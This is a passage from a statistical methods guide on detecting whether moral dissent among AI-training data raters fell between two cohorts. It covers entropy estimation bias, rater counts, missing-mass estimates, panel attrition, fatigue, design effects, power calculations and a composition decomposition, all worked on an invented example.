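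Pooling is useful for comparing two cohorts' answers to the same item. The effective number for the pooled cohorts, divided by the effective number derived from their average entropy, is 1 if the cohorts answered identically and 2 if they have no answer in common. This ratio is 1.11 for the nurse item, where comparing the two entropies understates the change in the answers. It is only 1.004 for the dying relative, although more than two-fifths of the dissent has gone, because a comparison of whole distributions gives most weight to the large majority that stayed the same.

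Jost insists on converting to effective numbers before taking such a ratio. He imagines two bird communities, each with 50 equally common species and none shared. Each community contains half the total diversity, so the ratio of effective numbers is 0.50. Dividing the raw entropies gives 0.85, and dividing the raw Gini-Simpson indices gives 0.99, which would normally suggest that the communities are almost the same.

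### Why small groups seem to agree

Nobody knows the true shares, so projects put the observed shares into the entropy formula. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, explain why this "plug-in" estimate is too low on average. The observed shares scatter around the true ones, and the entropy curve bends downwards, so the average entropy at the observed shares is lower than the entropy at the true shares.

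With yes/no answers and true dissent of 12.5%, the true entropy is 0.377. If five raters label each item, about 51% of items show no dissent and have an observed entropy of zero. Another 37% have a four-to-one split, with an entropy of 0.500, and the remaining 12% have a three-to-two split, with 0.673. The average observed entropy is therefore 0.264, compared with 0.349 for 20 raters per item. If a project used 20 raters per item for its first cohort and five for its second, average observed entropy would fall by about 24% even if true dissent stayed the same.

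The standard remedy is the Miller-Madow correction, which adds a small amount for each possible answer beyond the first:

$$H_{\text{MM}} = H_{\text{plug-in}} + \frac{K-1}{2N}$$

Here *K* is the number of possible answers and *N* is the number of raters on the item. For a yes/no question, the correction adds 0.1 with five raters and 0.025 with 20.

| Raters per item | Expected entropy, uncorrected | Expected entropy, corrected | Items on which nobody dissents | Highest true dissent compatible with no dissenters |
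|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.264 | 0.364 | 51% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.349 | 0.374 | 7% | 14% |

The correction reduces the false fall from 24% to under 3%, but only if *K* counts the answers that raters could have given. If a program counts only the answers they gave, it adds nothing to unanimous items, where most of the shortfall comes from. The expected figures are then about 0.372 for 20 raters and 0.313 for five, which is still a false fall of 16%. *Miller-Madow Entropy Estimator* (Strimmer, 2021) documents an R function that takes a list of counts. Before relying on this or any similar tool, a project can test it on five identical answers to a yes/no question, which should give 0.1.

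This also shows that the correction is meant for averages. Five identical answers to one item don't establish that its entropy is 0.1.

Better entropy estimators exist for harder cases such as word frequencies, where most possible outcomes are rare and many never appear in a sample. Arora and colleagues compared six of them on such data. They also repeated a study of how strongly a noun's gender is associated with the adjectives that describe it. With their preferred estimator, the measured association fell from 20% to 11% of its maximum in Italian and from about 21% to 11% in Spanish. It remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages tested. Moral items with two or three fixed answers don't need such elaborate methods, but the study shows that bias in entropy estimates can account for nearly half of a published effect.

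Using the same number of raters for both cohorts removes the false fall when opinion is stable, but it doesn't correct the size of a real fall. If dissent drops from 12.5% to 7.3% on every item, true entropy falls by 31%, but the uncorrected average from five raters falls by 37%, from 0.264 to 0.166 nats. In the invented example, all 1,000 raters in each cohort answered the same question, so the bias is about 0.0005 nats and needs no correction.

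The last column of the table concerns single items, and no correction helps there. If true dissent were 45%, a group of five raters would include no dissenter about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, five identical answers are therefore compatible with anything from complete consensus to an almost even split. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dissenter, a project needs 23 raters on the item when true dissent is 12.5%, and 40 when it is 7.3%.

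### Counting pairs of raters who disagree

The Gini-Simpson index is also too low in small groups, but it has an exact correction. Klugmann and Kondermann derive the expected value of the plug-in estimate, and when no rater uses the "can't solve" option it is the true value multiplied by (1 − 1/*n*). With five raters, a true 0.219 becomes 0.175 on average. Multiplying the estimate by *n*/(*n* − 1) removes the bias, which gives

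$$\hat{G} = 1 - \sum_k \frac{n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of raters on the item and *n*ₖ is the number who gave answer *k*. The formula is simply the share of pairs of raters who disagree. If one rater in five dissents, that rater disagrees with each of the other four, so four of the ten possible pairs disagree and the estimate is 0.4. The plug-in version gives 0.32.

Averaged over many items, the pair count is right for any number of raters from two upwards. No correction can achieve this for entropy, because the expected value of anything calculated from *n* answers is a polynomial in the true shares, and entropy is not a polynomial. The pair count is therefore the safer measure of spread when the number of raters varies between items or cohorts. It still has the limitation shown by the nurse item, so the named positions should be reported with it.

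Klugmann and Kondermann also offer a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about which shares are plausible and updates it with the observed answers. For a single item, this produces a range that fairly reflects the uncertainty. But the starting assumption strongly affects the result when there are few raters, as they acknowledge. If a project starts by assuming that every level of dissent on a yes/no item is equally likely, it will estimate dissent at 14% when five raters all agree and at 4.5% when 20 do. A project that averaged such estimates and cut its raters from 20 to five would therefore report a rise in dissent even if all the raters agreed.

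### How many raters each item needs

The number of raters an item needs depends on what researchers want to know about it. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 raters judged whether the second sentence in each of 3,113 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained language models on soft labels made from 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 randomly chosen raters per item, or from all 100, then compared the models' predictions for new items with the full set of human answers.

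He used two main measures. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a predicted distribution is from the human one. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is most uncertain on the items where people disagree most. The percentages below show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-rater soft labels each subset achieved.

| Raters per item | Match to the label distribution | Ranking of items by disagreement |
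|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About 10 raters were enough for a good match, but ranking items by disagreement took 20 to 50. Kohli's explanation is that the divergence depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few raters can estimate well. Entropy depends more on the shares of the less common answers, which take more raters to estimate. He found a similar gap with a second model and, in what he calls an exploratory test, on 990 conversations that raters had judged safe or unsafe.

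These numbers describe how well models learn, and the main items are about sentence meaning and have no moral content. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact thresholds, to carry over to other tasks. He also always used all 100 raters' answers to decide when to stop training, which gave the models help that a small project would not have.

Two of his side results bear more directly on minority views because they compare the raters' own answers, without a model in between. The entropy of an item's labels from three raters correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten raters and 0.85 with 20. The shares of the less common answers were off by an average of 9.7 percentage points with five raters and 6.8 with ten. Both errors are larger than the entire 5.2-point fall in the invented example. Ten raters per item may therefore be enough to train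 a good model but far too few to tell whether the minority on a particular question has shrunk.

A project with a fixed budget of 1,000 answers could ask five raters about each of 200 items or 100 raters about each of ten. If dissent is similar across items, both designs estimate its average level about equally well, but only the second can show which items lost their dissenters. Kohli kept the set of items fixed and did not study this trade-off. The next section, on statistical power, covers how large the groups must be to detect a given change.

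*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests a cheaper arrangement, with more raters on items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer on items with strong consensus. But items on which raters took opposing stances were harder for the study's models to predict, and the models often underestimated the opposition. A project that used such a model to assign raters would therefore send too few to some of the most divided items. An item that seems to have consensus after five answers might be one of the 51% on which no dissenters happened to be asked. A project that varies the number of raters should still give each anchor item the same number in every cohort.

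### Reasons that nobody has given yet

When raters explain themselves in their own words instead of choosing from fixed answers, researchers don't know every position a rater could take, and some reasons will be missing from the data because no one who holds them took part. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* describes research showing that small interview samples pick up only the most common themes. Some of the studies it covers found 12 to 16 interviews adequate. A reason that 12.5% of people would give has a 12% chance of being absent from 16 interviews, but one that 2% would give has a 72% chance.

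Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The "missing mass" is the combined probability of everything that has not yet turned up. Their estimate of it is remarkably simple:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where *f*₁ is the number of reasons that exactly one person gave and *n* is the number of people who gave a reason. To see why it works, imagine leaving out one rater at a time and checking whether the remaining raters had given the same reason. The reasons that would have been missed are the ones with a single supporter.

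Suppose each of the 125 dissenters in the first invented cohort gives one reason for thinking the comforting lie wrong, and 15 of those reasons are each given by only one person. The estimated chance that another dissenter from the same population would give a new reason is then 15/125, or 12%.

The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/*n* and 0.617/*n*, which for 125 people means a typical error of up to 7 percentage points. A very small missing mass is even harder to estimate in proportional terms, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can do this accurately for every distribution. It also warns against giving unseen types a probability of zero.

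Comparing the reasons in two cohorts is harder than estimating what is missing from one. The second cohort has fewer dissenters (73), so it would produce fewer distinct reasons even if their thinking had not changed. Drawing 73 dissenters at random from the first cohort would equalize the numbers, but Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) explain in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that equal samples can make two groups look more alike than they are. A sample of a given size may capture nearly all the ideas in a group that has few, but a much smaller share in a group that has many.

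Their solution is to equalize coverage, the estimated share of the whole distribution that a sample has captured. It is close to one minus the Good-Turing estimate, with a small adjustment that uses *f*₂, the number of reasons given by exactly two people:

$$C = 1 - \hat{M}\,\frac{a}{a + 2f_2}, \qquad a = (n-1)\,f_1$$

If six reasons in the first cohort have two supporters each, its coverage is 88%. If the 73 dissenters in the second cohort give 11 reasons with one supporter and four with two, its coverage is 85%. The project would then remove raters at random from the first cohort until its coverage was also 85%, repeat this many times, and compare the average effective number of reasons with the second cohort's.

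These statistics all depend on deciding when two people have given the same reason. Wright and colleagues automatically split text written by language models into 70 million claims and grouped them by meaning. When they checked the grouping, about 14% of the claims they tested had wrongly been left out of a cluster. Such mistakes inflate the Good-Turing estimate, because one reason that two people worded differently is counted as two reasons with one supporter each. Nonsense answers also inflate it, since hardly any two are alike. People should therefore check the single-supporter reasons by hand, without knowing which cohort they came from.

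Even with perfect sorting, the absence of a rare reason proves little. In the first cohort, two of the 125 dissenters said that the dying have a right to prepare for death. If each of the 73 dissenters in the second cohort is just as likely to say so, there is a 31% chance that none of them will.

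## Setting up a fair comparison between two cohorts

Before a project asks why dissent fell between two cohorts, it has to make sure that both cohorts faced the same task and that the fall is larger than chance would produce. The steps are:

1. Choose the anchor items in advance and put them to both cohorts with identical wording, answer options, instructions and screens.
2. Ask the same number of raters about each anchor item in both cohorts, because entropy looks lower in small groups.
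3. Store every individual answer, including any that a filter later removes, under a code that stays with the rater.
4. Record the date and time of each answer and its place in the rater's sequence.
5. Record the tools and terms of the work, such as the platform, the pay, the version of the interface and any AI suggestions on the screen. Questions about AI use outside the task should come after the anchor items, so that they can't influence the answers.

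### Keeping the task the same

Identical screens matter because layout alone can move answers by more than the 5.2 points in the invented example. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts for marking the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Raters who saw both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, while those who went through their whole batch for hate speech and then again for offensive language marked 33.5%. They also cite survey research in which people answered differently depending on whether they were asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements. Opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones.

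A project that must change its interface can randomly assign half of the second cohort to the old version. The difference between the two halves measures the effect of the interface, and the project can compare the half that used the old version with the first cohort.

Adding a picture to a written scenario, or replacing the text with a picture, creates a new item. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the same five people judged a statement against a caption and later against the photograph that the caption described. Average entropy rose only from 0.47 to 0.54, which chance could explain, but the split of answers changed on 197 of the 225 items. Some answers would have changed even if the raters had seen the caption twice, because people aren't perfectly consistent. Still, comparing only the averages would have missed nearly all of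 these changes.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that the label a rater gives also depends on the items just before it. A rater may become more or less likely to repeat a label. If the second cohort judges a comforting lie straight after a series of violent crimes, the lie may look trivial. The simplest protection is to show the anchor items first, as a block, in an order that is either fixed for everybody or newly shuffled for each rater. A fixed order affects both cohorts equally, but the results then hold only for that order.

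### The same people or new ones

A *panel* is a group of people who answer the same questions more than once. The alternative is to draw a new sample of raters each time. *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman, 2018) used both methods to study dilemmas in which harming one person saves others. A panel that judged the dilemmas again after eight years showed no overall change, but a more recent sample approved of the sacrifice more than an earlier sample of the same age. Individuals probably kept their views, while younger generations held different ones.

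For labelling projects, the panel shows whether the same people now answer differently, and the new sample shows whether the current pool answers differently from the old one. A panel can't detect a change in recruitment, because it contains none of the new recruits. New samples can't show which individuals changed their answers, and a difference between them may come entirely from who signed up. (The next section covers how to adjust for that.)

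Panels also lose people between rounds. The dilemma study in the second section recruited 461 people and had 288 usable participants a week later, after dropouts and failed attention checks. Such losses can look like a change of opinion if dissenters are more likely to leave. Suppose that 70% of the majority in the first invented cohort return, but only 40% of the 125 dissenters do. The second round would then contain 50 dissenters among about 660 people, or 7.5%, even though nobody had changed their mind. The project should compare the second answers of those who returned with the first answers of the same people.

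Answering a second time can itself bring raters closer together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts, and their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either rater's new scores did with that rater's old ones. They may have understood the task better the second time. Their scores also changed most on the texts where they had disagreed most, as regression to the mean would predict. In a panel of moral raters, such convergence would look like minority views disappearing. Comparing the panel's second round with first-time raters who answer on the same date would help detect this effect.

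Results vary between new samples of raters, even over short periods. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) analysed nine repeated data collections, none of them about morality. In one, at least 68 people classified the complaint in each of 20 product reviews, and the collection ran five times at weekly intervals with new people each time. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.20 to 0.41 across the five runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shoppers' understanding of clothes sizes is unlikely to have changed much in a month, so most of that variation was probably ordinary fluctuation. A project can measure its own fluctuation by running the first cohort's anchor items twice, a week apart.

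Inel and colleagues compare repetitions partly by checking whether the majority answers match or the items keep the same rank order. These are sensible checks on whether a dataset is reproducible, but they can't detect the loss of a minority. If every item lost two-fifths of its dissenters, the majority answers and the ranking would stay the same.

### How working conditions can look like a change of opinion

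Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for auditing the effects of working conditions on preference labels. They call a lasting change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control during the work a "rater state shift". It becomes a problem for measurement when it affects the labels. They model the share of raters who give a particular answer as

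$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where *p*₀ is the share under normal conditions, *f* is the fraction of answers that come from raters in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the share.

In the invented example, *f*δ would have to equal −5.2 points to account for the whole fall. That would happen if 60% of the second cohort were hurried and 3.8% of the hurried raters answered "wrong", instead of 12.5%. It would also happen if 42% of the cohort had stopped reading and always clicked "not wrong". A larger cohort working under the same conditions would be biased by the same amount.

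Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework is a hypothesis and includes no data from raters. The evidence of psychological strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation, and its audit protocol tests the output of trained models instead of the people who labelled the data. Its list of warning signs is still useful to a project with its own records. The framework would lead us to expect labels to drift within a session, to shift after a run of distressing items, and to change for many raters at once when the rules or the workload change. If dissent falls hour by hour and recovers the next morning, tiredness is a better explanation than a change in moral views.

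Some small studies have found drift of this kind. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people read examples of a rhetorical device from research papers and marked the ones they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day, although the rate was steady within each batch. On 80 hidden repeats, this rater changed two labels to "annoying" and none the other way, which is too few to show whether their standard had shifted. The items came in random order, so the drift had little effect on comparisons between types of item. It would directly affect a comparison between cohorts, which depends on the overall level of dissent.

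Long runs of the same answer are another common sign of fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three raters through successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. For two of them, long runs became more common in the late batches, where agreement fell most steeply.

However, a real fall in dissent also lengthens runs, so longer runs don't prove fatigue. If the answers on successive items are unrelated, the average run length is one divided by the chance that two answers differ (the Gini-Simpson index from the previous section). On yes/no items that all had the same level of dissent as the invented question, the average run would lengthen from 4.6 to 7.4 answers as dissent fell from 12.5% to 7.3%, even if no rater were tired. A project can estimate the expected run length by shuffling each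 rater's own answers many times, and treat only the excess as a sign of fatigue.

A better test is to repeat some items within the same job. Each rater for *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about persuasion and manipulation of teenagers, labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again without seeing their earlier answers. If both cohorts repeat their anchor items this way, researchers can check whether dissent falls during the job and whether it falls further in one cohort than in the other. They can also compare the cohorts using only the first answers, which raters gave while fresh.

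Pay and instructions may have similar effects. Payment per item rewards speed more than payment per hour does, and a rater in a hurry may choose the expected answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list pay among the conditions that could matter but don't measure its effect. If a project has changed its pay or instructions since the first cohort, it can randomly assign part of the second cohort to the old conditions, as with a changed interface.

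### Testing whether chance explains the fall

Even under identical conditions, two random samples from the same population will differ somewhat. For two independent cohorts, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With shares of 12.5% and 7.3% and 1,000 raters in each cohort, the standard error of the fall is about 1.33 percentage points. The observed fall is 5.2 points, and its 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 2.6 to 7.8. The fall divided by its standard error, known as *z*, is about 3.9. If the two populations had the same level of dissent, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 10,000 comparisons.

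A panel would give a more precise answer. If the same 1,000 people had answered both times, with 92 switching to "not wrong" and 40 switching to "wrong", the net fall would again be 52. The interval would narrow to between 3.0 and 7.4 points, because lasting differences between people would no longer add to the uncertainty. This calculation requires the rater codes because the two totals don't show who switched.

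### When each rater gives several answers

The formula above assumes that every answer comes from a different person. Suppose instead that the invented project had obtained its 1,000 answers per cohort from 100 raters, each judging ten related items about comforting lies. Someone who objects to one such lie probably objects to others, so ten answers from one person carry less information than ten answers from ten people. The *design effect* measures the loss:

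$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per rater and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same rater. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 270 independent ones, and *z* drops from 3.9 to about 2.0. The interval widens to 0.2 to 10.2 points, so the same percentages would be compatible with anything from almost no change to the loss of most of the minority.

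The layout experiment had about 180 raters per layout, and each rater labelled about 50 tweets. If all the answers were independent, the gap of 6.7 points between the two layouts would have a *z* of nearly 10. If answers from the same rater had a correlation of 0.3, *z* would be about 2.5, which is still significant at the 5% level. Kern and colleagues adjusted their tests for raters who labelled many tweets.

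Ratings from people who work together can also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to 1,000 workers in groups of 200 who share the same conditions. If the correlation between members of a group is 0.1, the 1,000 workers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is their illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation directly among raters of this kind. But even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce *z* in the invented example from 3.9 to about 2.3. If each cohort came from a single contractor, no formula could separate a change over time from a difference between contractors.

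A project can avoid estimating the correlation between a rater's answers by resampling whole raters, which is called a cluster bootstrap. For the version with 100 raters, a computer draws 100 people at random from the first cohort, returning each to the pool before the next draw, and takes all ten answers from each person drawn. It does the same for the second cohort and calculates the fall in dissent. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling single answers would break up each rater's set of ten and make the interval too narrow. For a panel, each draw has to include the person's answers from both rounds.

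Resampling only the raters treats the ten items as fixed, so the interval applies to those ten. To draw conclusions about comforting lies in general, the project should resample the items as well. This will usually widen the interval, since another ten stories might have shown a different change.

### Testing many items

A project that tests 40 anchor items needs a stricter significance threshold to limit the false alarms described in the second section. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each item is 0.125%, which corresponds to a *z* of about 3.2. The fall in the invented example meets this threshold with 1,000 independent raters but not with 100 raters who gave ten answers each.

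Bonferroni limits the risk of even one false alarm, but it makes real changes harder to detect. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the items it flags. It ranks the 40 *p*-values (the probabilities of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest, and finds the highest rank *k* at which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{40}$$

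It then flags that item and every item ranked above it. This suits researchers who want a list of questions to investigate further and can accept a few mistakes in it.

It is often simpler to name one main test in advance, such as the average change in minority share across all anchor items, and treat individual items as supporting detail. The project should still publish every item's result, since opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

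### How many raters a smaller fall requires

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a change of a given size if it is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, each cohort needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent raters. Detecting a fall from 12.5% to 10% takes about 2,500 raters per cohort. The difference is squared in the denominator, so the number of raters rises steeply as the fall gets smaller.

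| Dissent falls from 12.5% to | Raters per cohort, one answer each | The same, with a Bonferroni correction for 40 items | Raters per cohort, ten related answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 510 | 1,080 | 190 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 5,280 | 930 |
| 11.5% | 16,600 | 35,000 | 6,130 |

The last column is for the average over ten items, and it assumes a correlation of 0.3 between answers from the same rater and the same fall on every item. Asking each person ten questions reduces the number of people needed, though it increases the total number of answers from 2,500 to about 9,300. Each further question reduces the number of people by less. With this correlation, detecting a fall to 10% would take at least about 750 raters per cohort, however many questions each one answered.

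With 1,000 independent raters per cohort, the invented project had only about a 42% chance of detecting a fall from 12.5% to 10%. The measured fall would have to be at least about 2.8 points to be significant, so any significant fall would overstate the true fall of 2.5 points. If a small project finds no significant change, it should publish the confidence interval, which shows how large a loss of dissent the data can't rule out.

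### Datasets that could serve as a first cohort

A brief search found no published study that gives moral anchor items to successive cohorts of raters and records their AI exposure. The closest work on moral judgment is by Hannikainen and colleagues, who repeated dilemmas over eight years, but with research participants rather than raters and for a different purpose. Inel and colleagues did the closest work on labelling.

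A project could still use an existing dataset as its first cohort and collect the second itself. The best-known candidate is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which raters judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and other problems. The questions about harm and bias have moral content, though they aren't moral dilemmas. The published files include each rater's code, gender, age group and race or ethnicity. The raters answered no later than 2023, so they had less opportunity to be exposed to AI than people recruited today, but their actual exposure is unknown.

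One part of DICES covers 990 conversations with 60 to 70 raters each, far more than the usual three to five. But all those ratings come from only 173 people in the United States and India, so each person judged about 340 to 400 conversations on average. If each person's answers were correlated at 0.3, the whole set would carry only as much information about the overall level of dissent as about 580 independent answers. A second cohort would need a similar workload. If its members rated only 20 conversations each, they would be less tired than the original raters, and the comparison would mix the effect of fatigue with any change of opinion.

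Partial losses of dissent are hard to detect in a single conversation. Suppose 12.5% of raters dissent on one, and 70 people rate it in each cohort. A standard test would detect a complete loss of dissent about 88% of the time, but would detect a halving only about 25% of the time. A huge second cohort wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty in the first 70 answers would remain. Even with unlimited new raters, the chance of detecting a fall from 12.5% to 4% would be only about 79%.

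The other part of DICES is better for checking whether the same people dissent repeatedly, because all 123 of its American raters judged all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Researchers would have to filter a second cohort the same way, or they could restore the 19 and compare unfiltered answers from both cohorts. Among the remaining 104 raters, a view with 12.5% support would have only 13 holders.

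The hate-speech data from the layout experiment have fewer answers per item but many more raters. Kern and colleagues published all 44,900 sets of labels with the raters' demographic details, and documented the screens and the collection period, November and December 2022. A project could reproduce one layout exactly and compare the overall share of tweets that raters mark as hate speech. Each layout had only three raters per tweet, which is too few to compare cohorts on individual tweets.

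Other recent datasets cover everyday conduct and AI safety. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten raters from a pool of 550 judged each scenario, either choosing the preferable action or marking the choice as neutral. Ten raters per scenario may be enough for an average over many scenarios, but are too few to follow a small minority on any single one.

PRISM and PluriHarms contain people's scores for both safety-related and ordinary questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked in both datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. The typical rater was routinely inconsistent. Some of this may reflect real differences between the prompts, which were not identical. A project that used either dataset as its first cohort should therefore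 ask some of its new raters the same questions twice.

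## Separating a changed rater pool from changed opinions

Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.2-point fall in the invented example, but the second cohort may have contained fewer people from groups that tend to object to comforting lies. The *composition effect* is the part of a fall that comes from who was recruited, and the *within-group change* is the part that remains when the mix of raters is held fixed.

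### How quickly a pool can change

*Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) combines six surveys of Mechanical Turk workers from 2008 and 2009. Indian workers made up 5% of respondents in November 2008 and 36% a year later, while the share of women fell from about 60% to 52% over the whole period. The earlier surveys paid one cent and the later ones ten, which may have attracted different people, but the later surveys alone also show a weaker version of the trend.

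Over the same year, the average age of workers fell from 32.9 to 31.6, even though the average age of American workers rose from 33.6 to 35.4. The overall average fell largely because Indian workers, who were several years younger, had become a much bigger part of the pool. A moral answer that is more common in one country than another could become rarer in the same way.

The country mix also depends on platform rules and the time of day. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, posted a short survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. The American share dropped sharply around May 2016, probably because Amazon had relaxed its limits on foreign sign-ups, and then slowly recovered. It also varied over each day, from about 45% of workers at 10:00 UTC to about 90% at midnight UTC. Two cohorts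 recruited in the same week could differ greatly in country mix if one job went up before dawn in New York and the other in the evening, so a project should post its jobs at the same hours in both rounds.

Individual workers don't stay on Mechanical Turk for long. Difallah and his co-authors estimate that half leave within 12 to 18 months, and at that rate only 25% to 40% would remain after two years. *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) estimates that half of the workers a typical laboratory can reach leave within about seven months, and at that rate about 9% would remain after two years. CloudResearch's *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?* reports that in each of three years, more than half of the American workers on the company's recruitment system were new to the platform.

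High turnover doesn't necessarily change the makeup of a rater pool, because newcomers may resemble the people they replace. CloudResearch's *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures* describes workers' overall demographics as remarkably stable, with a slow fall in the share of white workers and a slight rise in the share of Republicans. But newcomers can differ in ways that such figures don't capture. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite research finding that the workers who joined in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, made samples more representative of the American population but less attentive.

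### Pay, platform and refusal

A project that recruited its first cohort on Mechanical Turk may have to change its rater pool. Amazon announced that it would permanently close the marketplace on 30 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Mechanical Turk paid a few cents per task, whereas many newer firms sell the work of selected experts.

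Pay affects who applies. The average worker in the 2009 surveys earned just under $2 an hour, and 27% of the Indian workers needed the money at least sometimes to make ends meet, compared with 14% of the Americans. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, follows a woman who had lost her content-marketing work to AI. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to the website of Mercor, a newer firm, but she found it suspicious and left. Some weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation to apply and got a job producing training data. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a similar workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. These reports contain no data on moral views, but a project that moved from the old kind of workforce to the new one would have little reason to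 assume that the two held the same views.

Some people will refuse the work because they distrust AI companies or don't want to train their own replacement. The woman in the Chinese report was dismayed at teaching a model to do her old job, but took the work because she was short of money. Someone with savings might have turned it down. Nobody seems to have counted such refusals. They would affect answers to the invented question if people who distrust AI are also stricter about deception, which is plausible but untested. A project can at least record how many people it invited and how many declined, and ask those who declined why.

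### Dividing the fall into two parts

If a project has relevant information about each rater, it can estimate how much of a fall came from recruitment. Suppose the invented project asked its raters whether they attend religious services at least once a month, and calls those who do "observant".

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Observant raters | 300 | 150 |
| Observant raters who answered "wrong" | 90 (30%) | 39 (26%) |
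| Other raters | 700 | 850 |
| Other raters who answered "wrong" | 35 (5%) | 34 (4%) |
| All raters who answered "wrong" | 125 (12.5%) | 73 (7.3%) |

Observant raters fell from 30% to 15% of the pool, and dissent fell slightly in both groups. A cohort's overall dissent is the average of its groups' dissent rates, weighted by the size of each group:

$$p_t = \sum_g w_{g,t}\, r_{g,t}$$

Here *w* is group *g*'s share of cohort *t*, and *r* is the share of that group who dissent. One way to divide the fall is to change the mix of groups first and then the dissent rates. Moving 15% of the cohort from a group with 30% dissent to one with 5% lowers the total by 3.75 points, which leaves 1.45 points for the change in rates. If the rates change first, they account for 1.9 points and the mix for 3.3. The results differ because the gap between the two groups' dissent rates narrowed from 25 points to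 22.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a decomposition that avoids this arbitrary choice by averaging the two orders:

$$p_1 - p_2 = \sum_g (w_{g,1}-w_{g,2})\,\frac{r_{g,1}+r_{g,2}}{2} \;+\; \sum_g (r_{g,1}-r_{g,2})\,\frac{w_{g,1}+w_{g,2}}{2}$$

The first sum is the composition effect and the second is the within-group change. If you multiply out the brackets, the cross terms cancel, so the two parts always add up to the whole fall. For the invented cohorts, in percentage points,

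$$\text{composition} = 0.15 \times 28 - 0.15 \times 4.5 \approx 3.5$$

$$\text{within-group} = 0.225 \times 4 + 0.775 \times 1 \approx 1.7$$

About two-thirds of the fall therefore came from recruiting fewer observant raters. The remaining 1.7 points could be a change of opinion, but they could also be chance. The standard error of the within-group change is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_g \bar{w}_g^{\,2}\left(\frac{r_{g,1}(1-r_{g,1})}{n_{g,1}}+\frac{r_{g,2}(1-r_{g,2})}{n_{g,2}}\right)}$$

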